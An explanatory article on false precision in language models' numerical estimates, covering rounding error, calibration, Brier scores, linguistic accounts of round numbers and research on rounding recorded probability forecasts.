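# False precision in numerical estimates from language models: rounding, hedging and calibration

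## What false precision is and why a model's number can mislead

False precision means stating a number with more digits or a narrower range than the evidence supports. Scientists and engineers have rules against it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make this error easy to commit because they answer almost any question about a quantity and do arithmetic on guesses just as they do on data.

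Suppose someone who wants to open a café asks a model how many cups of coffee the shops in a city of 600,000 people sell each day. The model has no sales figures, so it bases its answer on the assumptions that 62% of people drink coffee, each of them drinks 1.7 cups a day, and they buy 35% of those cups outside the home.

600,000 × 0.62 × 1.7 × 0.35 = 221,340

The model answers "221,340".

The multiplication is correct. But even if the three guesses were right to the digits shown, so that 0.62 meant something between 0.615 and 0.625, for example, the product could lie anywhere from about 210,000 to about 233,000, which puts the second digit in doubt. The guesses are surely less accurate than that. With 55%, 1.5 cups and 25%, the answer would have been 123,750. With 70%, 2 cups and 45%, it would have been 378,000. Both sets look as plausible as the one the model used. The "340" at the end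 comes only from multiplying 6 × 62 × 17 × 35 and holds no information about the city.

Problems like this, which require a rough estimate built from plausible parts, are called Fermi questions, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested models on a large set of them, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Their answer key gives each answer only as an exponent of ten, which is 13 for the pennies. The café answer would be 5 in the same format, meaning hundreds of thousands.

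Keeping all the digits during a calculation does no harm. NIST (2019), the United States standards institute, tells calibration laboratories to leave intermediate values unrounded and to round the final result only after determining its uncertainty. The fault lies in reporting too many digits. The international guide to measurement uncertainty, published by a joint committee of standards bodies (JCGM, 2008), warns against "an excessive number of digits" and recommends rounding a result to fit its uncertainty. For example, a resistance of 10.05762 ohms with an uncertainty of 0.027 ohms becomes 10.058 ohms. A laboratory can follow that rule because it has calculated the uncertainty. The model in the example never did, so it had no reason to stop at one digit rather than another.

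Extra digits can mislead because people read them as a sign of precision. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews linguistic research showing that speakers often say 50 when they mean 47, and that listeners take the round number as approximate but infer from a number like 52 that somebody knows the exact value. A person who says "221,340 cups" has normally counted something, so a café owner who reads a chatbot's answer the same way will mistake a guess for a count. Too few digits can also mislead by making a good system look worse than it is, as Microsoft notes in its design advice for AI products.

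Models sometimes give a range instead of a single number. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, a test of numerical forecasting, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave one without being told to when they asked for the population of Montreal in 2027. This example doesn't show whether such ranges are reliable.

### Estimates and exact figures

The café answer is an estimate, meaning a figure that a model infers or guesses. Figures that a model looks up, or computes exactly from data it has received, should keep their digits. If the café owner had supplied the 62%, the 1.7 and the 35% and asked for the product, 221,340 would have been exactly right and "about 220,000" would have been a worse answer. Whether the same digits are false precision therefore depends on where the inputs came from.

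Rounding can do real damage when the figure is one that can be looked up. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), which proposes a protocol for verifying the figures in models' answers, gives an example in which a model puts the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 at 6%, when the World Bank's official figure was 5.7%. The paper is right to treat this as an error, since three tenths of a point is a lot in a growth rate and the correct figure was available to copy. A model told to round every number would make this mistake repeatedly.

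Qin and Andriushchenko had to make the same distinction when they built their test, so they excluded questions that simple calculation or factual recall could answer. The distinction is less clear in ordinary use. A model that gives a city's population from memory, without a document to consult, is doing something between looking it up and guessing. It is probably safest to treat such a figure as an estimate unless the model can point to a source.

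### Precision, accuracy and calibration

In the term "false precision", precision means how finely someone states a number, whether in the number of digits or the narrowness of a range. In its 1994 guidelines on measurement uncertainty, NIST notes that the international vocabulary of measurement leaves "precision" undefined because the word has so many definitions, and cites a standard that defines it as close agreement between repeated test results. By that standard, a model that returned 221,340 ten times in a row would be very precise, even if the number were wrong by half.

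Accuracy is closeness to the true value. JCGM advises against calling this precision. Calibration is the match between the uncertainty someone states and the errors they make. It is a property of a run of answers, so nobody can judge it from a single one.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Say the true figure for the city is 230,000 cups.

Suppose the model answers "221,340, and with 90% probability between 130,000 and 380,000", and nine in ten of its 90% ranges contain the truth. The answer is close and the range is well calibrated, so the only fault is that the figure has too many digits. If a model with the same record answers "roughly 100,000, and with 90% probability between 30,000 and 350,000", the rounding is suitably coarse and the range is still well calibrated, but the central figure misses by more than half, which is a failure of accuracy. The answer "about 200,000,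 and with 90% probability between 1,000 and 50 million" fails only in calibration. Its central figure is round and not far off, but ranges that wide would contain the truth practically every time, rather than 90% of the time.

Unlike that last model, which is underconfident, real models tend to be overconfident. The 99% ranges that Epstein and colleagues collected contained the true answer only about 65% of the time.

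### How far off, or how likely to be right

Much of the research on uncertainty in language models studies the probability that an answer is correct, rather than the size of an error. In a typical prompt, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks a model for a whole number from 0 to 100 "based on how likely your answer is to be correct". In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) likewise sets the goal that a model should faithfully report the probability that it is correct, so that users know when to rely on it.

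Asking a model how confident it is that its answer is correct works well for the capital of France but badly for the number of cups of coffee a city buys. The chance that the city buys exactly 221,340 cups is close to zero, so a well-calibrated model would report a confidence near 0, and the café owner still wouldn't know whether the truth is nearer 200,000 or 20,000. The owner could instead ask for the probability that the answer is within, say, 10% of the truth, but that is already a question about a range.

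*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty, which is a property of the whole spread of answers a model might give, from confidence, which applies to one particular answer. For a quantity, the user needs the spread. Qin and Andriushchenko argue that the common methods for measuring models' uncertainty, developed mostly for questions with discrete answers, do not extend to continuous quantities. In the survey by Ulmer and colleagues, 61% of the methods in 53 publications since 2022 express uncertainty as a number, typically on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 100. Results from that literature may carry over to estimates of quantities, but researchers need to test whether they do.

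The two overlap in forecasts, because the probability of a future event is itself an estimate. A forecaster who gives a 73.4% chance of rain may be falsely precise in the same way as the café model.

### Measuring calibration

The basic measure for ranges is coverage, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. If a model gives 90% ranges for 200 quantities, about 180 of the ranges should contain the true value. A model could get perfect coverage by always giving a range from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a serious test also has to penalise width.

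For probabilities of events the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that the city will buy more than 200,000 cups tomorrow:

if it does, (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; if it does not, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

The Brier score is an average over many forecasts, and lower is better. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the "strictly proper" scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. If the real chance is 70%, stating 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and stating 90% has an expected score of 0.25. Forecasters also score better for telling likely events from unlikely ones, so the Brier score measures more than calibration.

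Ranges and percentages are easy to score, but hedges are harder. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "about", "roughly" or "I am not sure", that marks a number as approximate or uncertain without specifying how large the error might be. One can still check whether a model uses "about" more often with its bad estimates than with its good ones.

### The model's calibration and the user's

So far this section has described model calibration, the match between the uncertainty a model states and how often, or by how much, it is wrong. The café owner does not benefit from this directly, because the business plan depends on user calibration, the match between a person's confidence in the number after reading the answer and how accurate the number is. Band and colleagues define a model as linguistically calibrated if its text enables its users to make calibrated forecasts. Under this definition,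 calibration depends on the reader, so a paragraph that serves a statistician well could fail somebody else.

Users can misjudge how reliable an answer is even when the model's own confidence is well calibrated. The model might give an estimate of 221,340 with a realistic range of 130,000 to 380,000, and the café owner might copy only the 221,340 into a spreadsheet. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured a similar loss of information about uncertainty in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 122 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, each with the model's ordinary explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also extracted each model's internal confidence, which they did not show to the participants. The internal confidence matched the models' real accuracy much better than the participants' judgements did. Given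 one right answer and one wrong one, the internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. The participants rated the right one higher about 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

These models are now old, and the questions had right and wrong answers instead of quantities. The models also hadn't stated their internal confidence to anyone. So the experiment shows that useful information didn't reach the reader, which is slightly different from a reader ignoring a good range.

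A user who knows how accurate a model's estimates tend to be can form a roughly accurate belief even from a falsely precise number. For example, a café owner who has checked fifty of the model's estimates and found them typically within 40% of the truth can read "221,340" as "somewhere between 160,000 and 370,000".

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports the nearest experiment. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities a photograph showed, then saw advice with a confidence level and could revise. The advice was right about 80% of the time, and its confidence was roughly calibrated. Participants' accuracy rose from 64–73% before the advice to 74–77% after it, still lower than if they had always followed it. When the researchers overstated the confidence of the same advice, participants'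 final answers became more accurate and more confident.

That result is real but limited evidence against the view that honest confidence is always the most useful kind. The "AI" advice was an average of other people's answers. More importantly, the experiment measured accuracy and confidence, and it did not show that anyone's beliefs became better calibrated. A good part of the gain may have come from reliance, meaning how far a person follows the advice whether or not it is right. Greater reliance improves accuracy when the advice is more accurate than the person taking it. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that their method can mislead users and is not for practical use.

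### Two questions

A remedy for false precision must therefore make the model's signals of uncertainty, whether rounding, ranges or hedges, match its real errors, and must also give people who see those signals better-calibrated beliefs about the number.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each question. Tests of models address the first directly, since a tester can compare every range or hedge with the true value. Recorded forecasts help with a narrower part of it, because researchers can round old forecasts and check whether the Brier score gets worse, which shows whether the finer digits carried any information. Theory can be used to calculate how much information a given amount of rounding loses and what a listener could reasonably infer from a round number, but experiments on readers are needed to find out what people do infer. Those experiments bear on the second question, but may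 measure only what people think a number means. Experiments with people who use AI advice come closest to the café owner's situation, but if participants are asked only whether an answer is right, the results don't show how far from 221,340 they would expect the truth to be.

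## What rounding discards and what a round number tells a listener

Rounding an uncertain estimate usually does little harm to its accuracy, and the harm is easy to calculate. Let d be the rounding step, so that a model rounding to the nearest 10,000 has d = 10,000. Rounding then moves the figure by at most d/2 up or down. If every shift in that interval is equally likely, the average squared shift is

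(1/d) × ∫ x² dx, taken from −d/2 to d/2, = d²/12.

The estimate had an error of its own before the rounding. Call that error e and the shift from rounding r. The squared error of the rounded figure is (e + r)² = e² + 2er + r². If e and r are independent and r averages zero, the middle term averages zero too, which leaves

average squared error after rounding = s² + d²/12.

Here s is the standard error, the square root of the average squared error before rounding. It measures how far off the estimate typically is.

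Rounding to a step equal to the standard error multiplies the typical error by √(1 + 1/12), an increase of about 4%. Because the errors add as squares, the increase is tiny for fine steps and grows quickly for coarse ones. It is about 1% for a step of half the standard error, 15% for a step of twice the standard error, where the multiplier is √(1 + 4/12), and 53% for a step of four times the standard error. If the café estimate is typically off by 80,000 cups, rounding it to the nearest 10,000 increases the typical error by less than 0.1%.

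### Where the formula breaks down

It is reasonable to assume that e and r are independent across many different questions, whose true values fall anywhere between one round number and the next. The assumption fails when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Suppose the truth is 240,000 cups and a model's answers scatter around it with a standard error of 3,000. Rounding to the nearest 100,000 turns practically all of them into 200,000, which is off by 40,000, whereas the formula gives a typical error of 29,000. Averaging a thousand such answers doesn't help, because they all have the same error. If the truth were 200,000, rounding would remove the error altogether.

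Rounding can improve estimates of things that people set at round values, such as prices or the capacity of a hall. It can also help a forecaster who habitually overestimates, if it happens to lower the figures. But if an estimate is already the best guess that the available information allows, rounding can only make it worse on average, because its error is uncorrelated with anything calculated from that information, including the shift from rounding. Whether a language model's estimates are that good has to be tested.

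Rounding to one significant figure changes some numbers proportionally more than others. It reduces 149,000 to 100,000, a loss of about a third, but 949,000 to 900,000, a loss of about 5%. Squared error can also be the wrong measure near the ends of a scale. Rounding a 2% risk to the nearest 10 percentage points changes it by only two points, but the resulting 0% means that the event is impossible.

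### Multiplying three guesses

The café model multiplied the city's population by its guesses for the share of coffee drinkers (0.62), their daily cups (1.7) and the share bought outside the home (0.35). Suppose the guesses have standard errors of 10%, 20% and 30% of their own values, and that the three errors are independent. In a product, the relative errors combine approximately as

√(0.10² + 0.20² + 0.30²) = √0.14 ≈ 0.37,

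so the answer of 221,340 has a standard error of about 37%, or 83,000 cups.

Most of this comes from the worst guess, whose 30% error contributes 0.09 of the 0.14. Knowing exactly how many people drink coffee would only reduce the total error from 37% to 36%. A model that looks up one factor and guesses the others therefore gains very little accuracy, and should not add digits to its answer because of the lookup.

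A range for the result should extend further above the estimate than below it, because errors in a product multiply, and an estimate can as easily be double the truth as half of it. The usual choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, and the standard deviation of the logarithm here is 0.374. Dividing and multiplying 221,340 by e^(1.645 × 0.374), or 1.85, gives a 90% range of about 120,000 to 410,000.

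Even this range may be too narrow, because a model that overestimates the city's fondness for coffee will probably be too high on all three guesses. In the worst case, the relative errors add up to 60%, and the range becomes roughly 80,000 to 590,000.

Against uncertainty of this size, rounding the answer to 200,000 matters little. It moves the figure by just under 10% and raises the typical error by about 3%. Rounding each guess to one digit before multiplying is another matter:

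600,000 × 0.6 × 2 × 0.4 = 288,000

This is 30% above the unrounded product, because two of the roundings went up, by 18% and 14%, and only one went down, by 3%. The size of the error is partly luck, since 0.35 is exactly halfway between 0.3 and 0.4. Rounding it down would have given a product of 216,000, with the errors almost cancelling, but an estimate shouldn't depend on how a tie is broken.

This is why NIST tells laboratories to round only at the end of a calculation. But in a conversation with a chatbot, it isn't always clear which step is the last. The café owner may multiply the model's answer by an expected market share and then by a price, which would make that answer an intermediate figure.

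### Why round numbers sound approximate

Rounding also changes what a listener infers from a number. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people interpret each other on the assumption that speakers cooperate. His maxims, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, include Quantity (be as informative as the conversation requires, and no more) and Quality (try to say what is true). These can conflict when a speaker's evidence is too thin for the answer the listener wants. "About 200,000 cups" is a compromise between "221,340 cups", which goes beyond the café model's evidence, and "a lot of cups", which is too vague to help anyone plan a café. A listener who assumes cooperation will suppose that someone who gives all six digits thinks they are needed and has grounds for them.

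People often say things that are slightly false without misleading anybody. *Pragmatic Halos* (Lasersohn, 1999) gives an example in which Mary arrives fifteen seconds after three and someone reports that she came at three o'clock. Lasersohn holds that the report is strictly false but close enough for practical purposes. He says the exact meaning of "three o'clock" has a pragmatic halo, a set of other times that differ from it only in ways that don't matter in the context. Words such as "exactly" shrink the halo.

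Whether a statement is close enough to the truth depends on its purpose as well as how far off it is. In another of Lasersohn's examples, attackers are waiting for a town to fall asleep. "The townspeople are asleep" is good enough if a few insomniacs are still up, but not if the people still up are lookouts. Lasersohn also notes that when minutes matter, someone who tells the time by the sun couldn't properly say "exactly three o'clock", even if three was the closest reading the method allowed. The café model is in much the same position when it prints "221,340".

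A halo covers the differences a listener can ignore, even if the speaker knows the exact figure. *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* describes a speaker who knows that exactly 489 people attended a rally and can acceptably say that five hundred did. *Modeling (im)precision in context* lists reasons a well-informed speaker might round: a rounded time is still right if the speaker's watch is a few minutes out, and round numbers may be easier to say, understand or remember. *Loose Talk, Scale Presuppositions and QUD* (2019) ties the loose reading to the question under discussion. On any of these accounts, "200,000" could mean that the model had no better figure, or that it had one but treated the extra precision as unnecessary. A café owner needs to know which of these is true to judge how far to trust the number.

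In *Be Brief and Vague!* (2002), the linguist Manfred Krifka tries to explain why listeners read some numbers loosely and not others. In his example, Amsterdam is 965 kilometres from Vienna. If someone says "one thousand kilometres", it is pedantic to reply, "No, you're wrong, it's 965." The same reply is fine if they say "972", though 972 is much closer to the truth. The speaker's choice of number sets a level of precision, and listeners hold the speaker to it. Krifka also describes an American road sign that gives the distance to Eagle Pass as 7 miles and, underneath, 11.265 km. The conversion is correct, but the extra digits come from multiplying a rounded number by a constant, much as the café model's extra digits came from multiplying guesses.

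His first explanation needed two preferences, one for short expressions and one for approximate readings. He kept only the first in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* (2007), because people often mean round numbers exactly. Someone selling a car for one thousand euros, for example, will not accept a little less just because the number is round.

A listener expects a whole number between 1 and 100, has no idea which, and thinks the speaker is equally likely to mean it exactly or only to within 10%. The speaker says "thirty-eight". An approximate speaker could have used any number from "thirty-five" to "forty-one" and would have chosen "forty" because it is the shortest, so this speaker must mean exactly 38.

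A speaker who says "forty" may mean exactly 40 or about 40. The number has a probability of 0.01 of being exactly 40 and about 0.08 of falling in the span around 40 that the approximate reading covers, so the listener does better to assume the approximate reading. By the same reasoning, the listener should take "50" as approximate and "52" as exact, because anybody who meant "52 or so" would have said "fifty".

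Krifka acknowledges that shortness alone can't explain why round numbers sound approximate. The numerals 100 and 103 have the same number of digits, and "forty-five minutes" sounds more approximate than "forty minutes" despite being longer. He therefore adds a preference for coarse scales. Forty-five is on the scale of quarter-hours, but forty appears only on a finer one, so a speaker who says "forty minutes" must be counting in smaller steps. The scale preference matters for chatbots because they mostly write numbers as digits, and a round number in digits is often as long as a precise one.

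Krifka's argument depends on precision taking the speaker extra effort. It takes the café model none, so a listener can't conclude that the figure is accurate just because the model said 221,340 instead of 200,000. If a developer told the model to round everything, a listener also couldn't tell whether "200,000" was a guess or a rounded fact.

Not all linguists accept that round numbers are approximate by default. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, contrast Krifka's view with Ariel's earlier proposal that "forty" means exactly forty because "thirty-nine" and "forty-one" are available for the neighbouring values. The readers they tested allowed speakers to round but mostly took bare round numbers as exact.

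### How approximate is "1,000"?

A listener who hears a round number as approximate must still judge how wide a range it covers. Krifka points out that "one thousand" fits several scales. On a scale that counts in thousands, the true value would lie between 500 and 1,500. Counting in hundreds would narrow that to 950 to 1,050, and counting in tens to 995 to 1,005. The scale could also count in ones. He thinks listeners will prefer one of the two coarsest scales, but the range for thousands is ten times as wide as the range for hundreds.

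None of these readings gives the range of 500 to 2,000 that someone unsure by a factor of two would have in mind, because the scales are evenly spaced and the uncertainty is a ratio. Krifka also allows logarithmic scales. On a scale of powers of ten, like the one Epstein and colleagues used for their Fermi questions, 1,000 stands for everything from about 320 to 3,200. Adding "roughly" rules out the exact reading but doesn't show which of the others is meant.

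A round number can also mislead a listener who correctly identifies the scale of rounding. A café owner who hears "200,000" and takes it as rounded to the nearest hundred thousand will imagine a value between 150,000 and 250,000. Under the lognormal distribution above, the true value has only a 48% chance of falling in that range. Although the figure is rounder than most people would make it, it still suggests more knowledge than the model has.

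The formula for the loss from rounding shows that the problem is general. The table assumes that errors are normally distributed and that estimates are spread evenly across the rounding step.

| Rounding step, in standard errors | Increase in typical error | Chance that the truth is within half a step of the rounded figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 37% |
| 2 | 15% | 61% |
| 4 | 53% | 80% |
| 8 | 152% | 90% |

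If the rounding step is small enough to do little harm, a listener who reads the rounded number literally will infer a range that misses the truth more often than not. For the implied range to work as a 90% range, the step has to be eight standard errors, and the rounded figure is then two and a half times as far off as the original. Rounding can remove digits that nobody should rely on, but it is a poor way to state how uncertain a number is. A listener might assume a wider range, but nothing in the number indicates that they should.

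### Lewis's case for keeping the digits

*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Gregory Lewis, Effective Altruism Forum, 2020) argues that people should not round their guesses to look modest. Its main example is a forecaster who puts the chance of the United Nations declaring a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, off the top of their head. Saying "10%" or "pretty unlikely" instead discards information, even though it seems more honest, and anyone who uses the 10% in a longer calculation starts with a figure one sixth too low.

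Lewis would keep the 12% and add a statement of its resilience, meaning how little more thought or evidence would be expected to change the estimate. Two estimates can have the same probability but different resilience. More thought will hardly change the 50% chance that a coin lands heads. Someone might also give a 50% chance that it is before noon in an unfamiliar town, but a few seconds of searching would move that estimate close to 0% or 100%.

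When someone could eventually learn the true value, he suggests giving a standard error or a range, as in "I think Alice is 165 cm tall (95 CI: 130-190)". For a forecast such as the famine, where nobody will ever learn the "right" probability, he suggests a comparison with a better forecaster. This could be the same person after more work, so the forecaster might say that another five hours would probably shift the 12% by six points. It could also be a panel of excellent forecasters, whose median the forecaster might place between 0% and 45%.

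One defence of rounding is that the last digits of an amateur's forecast are noise. Lewis replies that they can carry information even if nobody could reliably tell a 42% chance from a 43% one. A forecaster torn between 10% and 15%, but leaning towards 10%, might say 12%, and rounding would discard that lean. Rounding would be harmless only if people held only a few fixed degrees of belief and the variation between them was noise, which Lewis finds implausible. He also cites recorded forecasts that rounding made measurably worse.

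The other defence of rounding is that the extra digit adds too little to bother with, and that a decision which flips between 10% and 12% is too fragile to take seriously. Lewis answers that a decision this sensitive to one guess is a reason to improve the guess. If there is no time to improve it, one should still act on the unrounded figure, which is slightly better on average. This agrees with the earlier result that rounding a best guess can only add error, but the argument holds only if the figure is a best guess. If a language model gives 12% on one run and 25% on the next, the average of several runs would be a better figure to keep than either.

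A language model's estimate can be resilient but wrong. If a model returns 221,340 however long it works on the question, its estimate is resilient, but the city may still buy 400,000 cups. Developers could test resilience quite easily by running the model again with more time or access to a search engine and seeing how far the estimate moved. A range for the true value is harder to get right, but it answers the question the café owner asked.

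### Half the information, or hardly any of it

Lewis also claims that rounding percentages to the nearest 10% loses half the information, and one commenter supplied the arithmetic. A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities, so choosing among 100 percentages takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and choosing among ten multiples of 10% takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3. Including both 0% and 100% gives 101 and 11 values, or 6.66 and 3.46 bits, still a loss of nearly half.

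Other commenters doubted that this was the right measure. For someone who has no idea what Lewis thinks, learning that he puts the chance at roughly 20% seems to provide most of the useful information, and whether he meant 18% or 23% matters much less. Another said he usually valued the first digit of a percentage far more than the second, except when the decision depended on something like whether the risk was above 1%.

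The d²/12 formula quantifies this objection. A listener who knows only that the forecast is between 0 and 100, and guesses 50, will typically be off by 29 points. Knowing the forecast to the nearest ten points reduces this error to 2.9 points, and knowing it to the nearest point reduces it to 0.29. The first digit therefore removes 26 points of error and the second only 2.6, although both carry the same number of bits. These figures cover only the listener's error about what the forecaster believes. If that belief is itself 15 points off, the second digit reduces the listener's total error by even less.

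Lewis accepted that the first half of the information is more valuable than the second and described this as a case of diminishing returns. That seems right, so losing "half the information" is not by itself a persuasive argument against rounding. But diminishing returns don't justify rounding either, because a digit of small value is still worth keeping if it does no harm, and whether it does harm depends on the reader.

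### The reader each side has in mind

Some commenters who liked the argument thought the phrasing too clumsy for general use. One asked whether an organisation writing about climate change for the public should attach a resilience claim to every probability. Another preferred plain ranges because they are shorter and easier for lay people. But ranges are ambiguous when the quantity is a probability. A third commenter objected that "30–50%" makes no formal sense, because somebody who gives even odds to two theories, one implying a 30% chance and the other 50%, has a probability of 40%. The reply was that the range can mean where the estimate would probably end up after more thought, which is a shorter way to state resilience.

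The more serious objection was that precise figures impress people. A man in a pub who hears that there is a 12.4% chance of famine in Sudan will take the speaker for an expert, even if the speaker knows nothing about Sudan. Another commenter suspected that some of this effect would remain even if the speaker also said how resilient the estimate was. He suggested saying "roughly 10%", likely to move "by about 5%", but said he had no evidence on the point. The resilience statement can also be falsely precise. In the LessWrong discussion *use resilience instead of imprecision to communicate*, a commenter argued that someone who can't give upper and lower bounds for an estimate shouldn't say that an hour's thought might change it by a factor of two.

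Lewis's case assumes a reader who understands what a standard error or a 95% range is and includes it in any calculation that uses the estimate. For that reader, the full figure with an honest range is better than a rounded one. The commenters' objection assumes a reader who treats digits as a sign of expertise and forgets the qualification, like the café owner who copies only the 221,340 into a spreadsheet.

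But rounding also requires readers to recognize "200,000" as approximate, guess how far off it might be, and avoid using it as an exact input later. The owner who copies 221,340 into a spreadsheet would presumably copy 200,000 the same way, and end up with a slightly worse number and no more doubt about it.

Lewis concedes that some listeners will take "12%" as accurate to the nearest percent whatever the speaker adds, and that "roughly 10%" will give them a better idea of what the speaker has in mind. He also thinks that a friend going into town should say "back in quarter of an hour-ish" and leave out the error analysis. He would save the full error analysis for high-stakes numbers, such as the deaths that a costly policy might prevent. A chatbot often can't tell how much is at stake, since the café owner may be idly curious or about to sign a lease.

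## What happens to accuracy when recorded forecasts are rounded

Researchers can use old forecasts to test Lewis's claim that the last digits of a rough guess carry information. They take probabilities that people gave for events whose outcomes are now known, compute the Brier score, round every probability and compute the score again. The people, questions and outcomes stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the rounding.

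Rounding can make forecasts less accurate without harming their calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to half of a set of events and 30% to the other half, and the events happen at exactly those rates. The average Brier score is 0.15. Rounding every forecast to 20% leaves the forecaster perfectly calibrated, because 20% of all the events happen, but the score worsens to 0.16. The forecaster has lost resolution. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains that resolution improves when forecasters sort events into more bins.

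### 888,328 political forecasts

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tests how rounding affects the accuracy of 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave percentages for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

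The researchers chose their rounding steps to imitate the language of intelligence reports. Phrases like "we assess" imply only that something is probably true, so they divide the scale into two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence divide it into three, and the official lists of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain" divide it into seven. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin, so with three bins anything above 67% became 83.3%. For each question, they calculated the percentage change in a group's average Brier score. An increase from 0.160 to 0.200, for example, counted as a 25% loss.

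The table gives the mean loss across questions, with the median in brackets. "Trained groups" worked in teams after an hour of training in probability, and superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year.

| Forecasters | Mean Brier score before rounding | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
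| Trained groups | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Friedman and colleagues conclude that coarse language consistently reduces accuracy. This is clearly true when forecasts are rounded into two or three bins. With seven bins, the mean loss for all forecasters was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the median loss was. An untrained person loses almost no accuracy by rounding to the nearest 14 percentage points, but the best forecasters lose a good deal more.

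### Why the losses exceed the simple rule

If forecasts are well calibrated, rounding raises the expected Brier score by the average squared change in the forecasts. This equals d²/12 when the forecasts are spread evenly within bins of width d. With seven bins, d is 1/7 and the increase is 0.0017, or about 1% of the overall score of 0.153. The observed losses are about twice the losses expected from this formula.

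One reason is that forecasts aren't evenly distributed. In this dataset, 19% were exactly 0% or 100%, and rounding moves each of those by half a step. The squared shift is then d²/4, three times the average that the rule assumes. With two bins, every forecast of 50% also moves by half a step, to either 25% or 75%.

| Bins | Loss if forecasts fall evenly | Loss if 19% are at 0% or 100% | Loss if all shift by half a step | Observed mean | Observed median |
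|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.1% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Three | 6.1% | 8.4% | 18.2% | 11.8% | 7.3% |
| Two | 13.6% | 18.8% | 40.8% | 31.4% | 22.1% |

The 19% explain part of the gap, and forecasts of 2% or 97% presumably explain some more. But the calculation assumes good calibration, and people who say 0% are sometimes wrong. Rounding 0% up to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, improves the Brier score if events forecast at 0% happen more than about 3.6% of the time. This may be why Friedman and colleagues found that rounding forecasts below 15% or above 85% slightly improved the median score for forecasters as a whole. It may also be why untrained individuals lost only 0.5% with seven bins, compared with the 0.9% expected from the rule for their score.

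The way the paper averages its results matters even more for superforecasters. If a superforecaster gives a 2% chance to something that doesn't happen, their Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7.1% raises the score to 0.0051, an increase of nearly 1,200%, although the score has changed by less than 0.005. A few questions like this can dominate an average of percentage changes.

They must have done so here. Even if rounding into seven bins moved every forecast by half a bin's width, the most it could, it would add only 0.0051 to a well-calibrated forecaster's score. That is 5.5% of the superforecasters' mean score of 0.093, far below the reported 40.4%. With two bins, the maximum increase would be 67%, but the reported increase is 562%. The medians better reflect a typical question, but they are also percentages of a very small number, the superforecasters' median score of 0.032.

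Rounding still reduced the superforecasters' accuracy in every part of the scale, including by an average of 7.0% on forecasts between 29% and 42%. The researchers report that their findings held when they moved forecasts to the average value in each bin instead of the midpoint.

The position of the bins mattered as much as their number. The US Director of National Intelligence recommends seven phrases with unequal ranges, such as "remote" for 1% to 5% and "almost certain" for 95% to 99%. Rounding to these ranges reduced superforecasters' accuracy by an average of 6.1%, compared with 40.4% for bins of equal width. A fixed step of 10 or 15 points is therefore a poor rule for probabilities, because it treats the difference between 1% and 8% like the difference between 51% and 58%.

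### How fine a step is worth keeping

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins that forecasts could be rounded into without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. The average was 6.1 bins per question, and the average superforecaster could use 11.3, or steps of about nine percentage points. Training and teamwork, which the project assigned at random, each raised the number by roughly half a bin. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting accuracy.

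Mellers and colleagues (2015) had earlier rounded forecasts to the nearest 0.05, 0.10 or 0.33 in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*. Rounding to the nearest 0.10 made superforecasters' Brier scores significantly worse, but by implication rounding to the nearest 0.05 did not. Two comparison groups lost accuracy only with rounding to the nearest 0.33.

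For a well-calibrated forecaster with a score of 0.093, the rule predicts that rounding to the nearest five points would worsen the score by only about 0.2%, so failing to detect a loss would not show that differences finer than five points are noise. A loss would be even harder to detect if most forecasts were already round. In the data that Friedman and colleagues used, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten points and another 25% were multiples of five, so this rounding would leave about three quarters of them unchanged.

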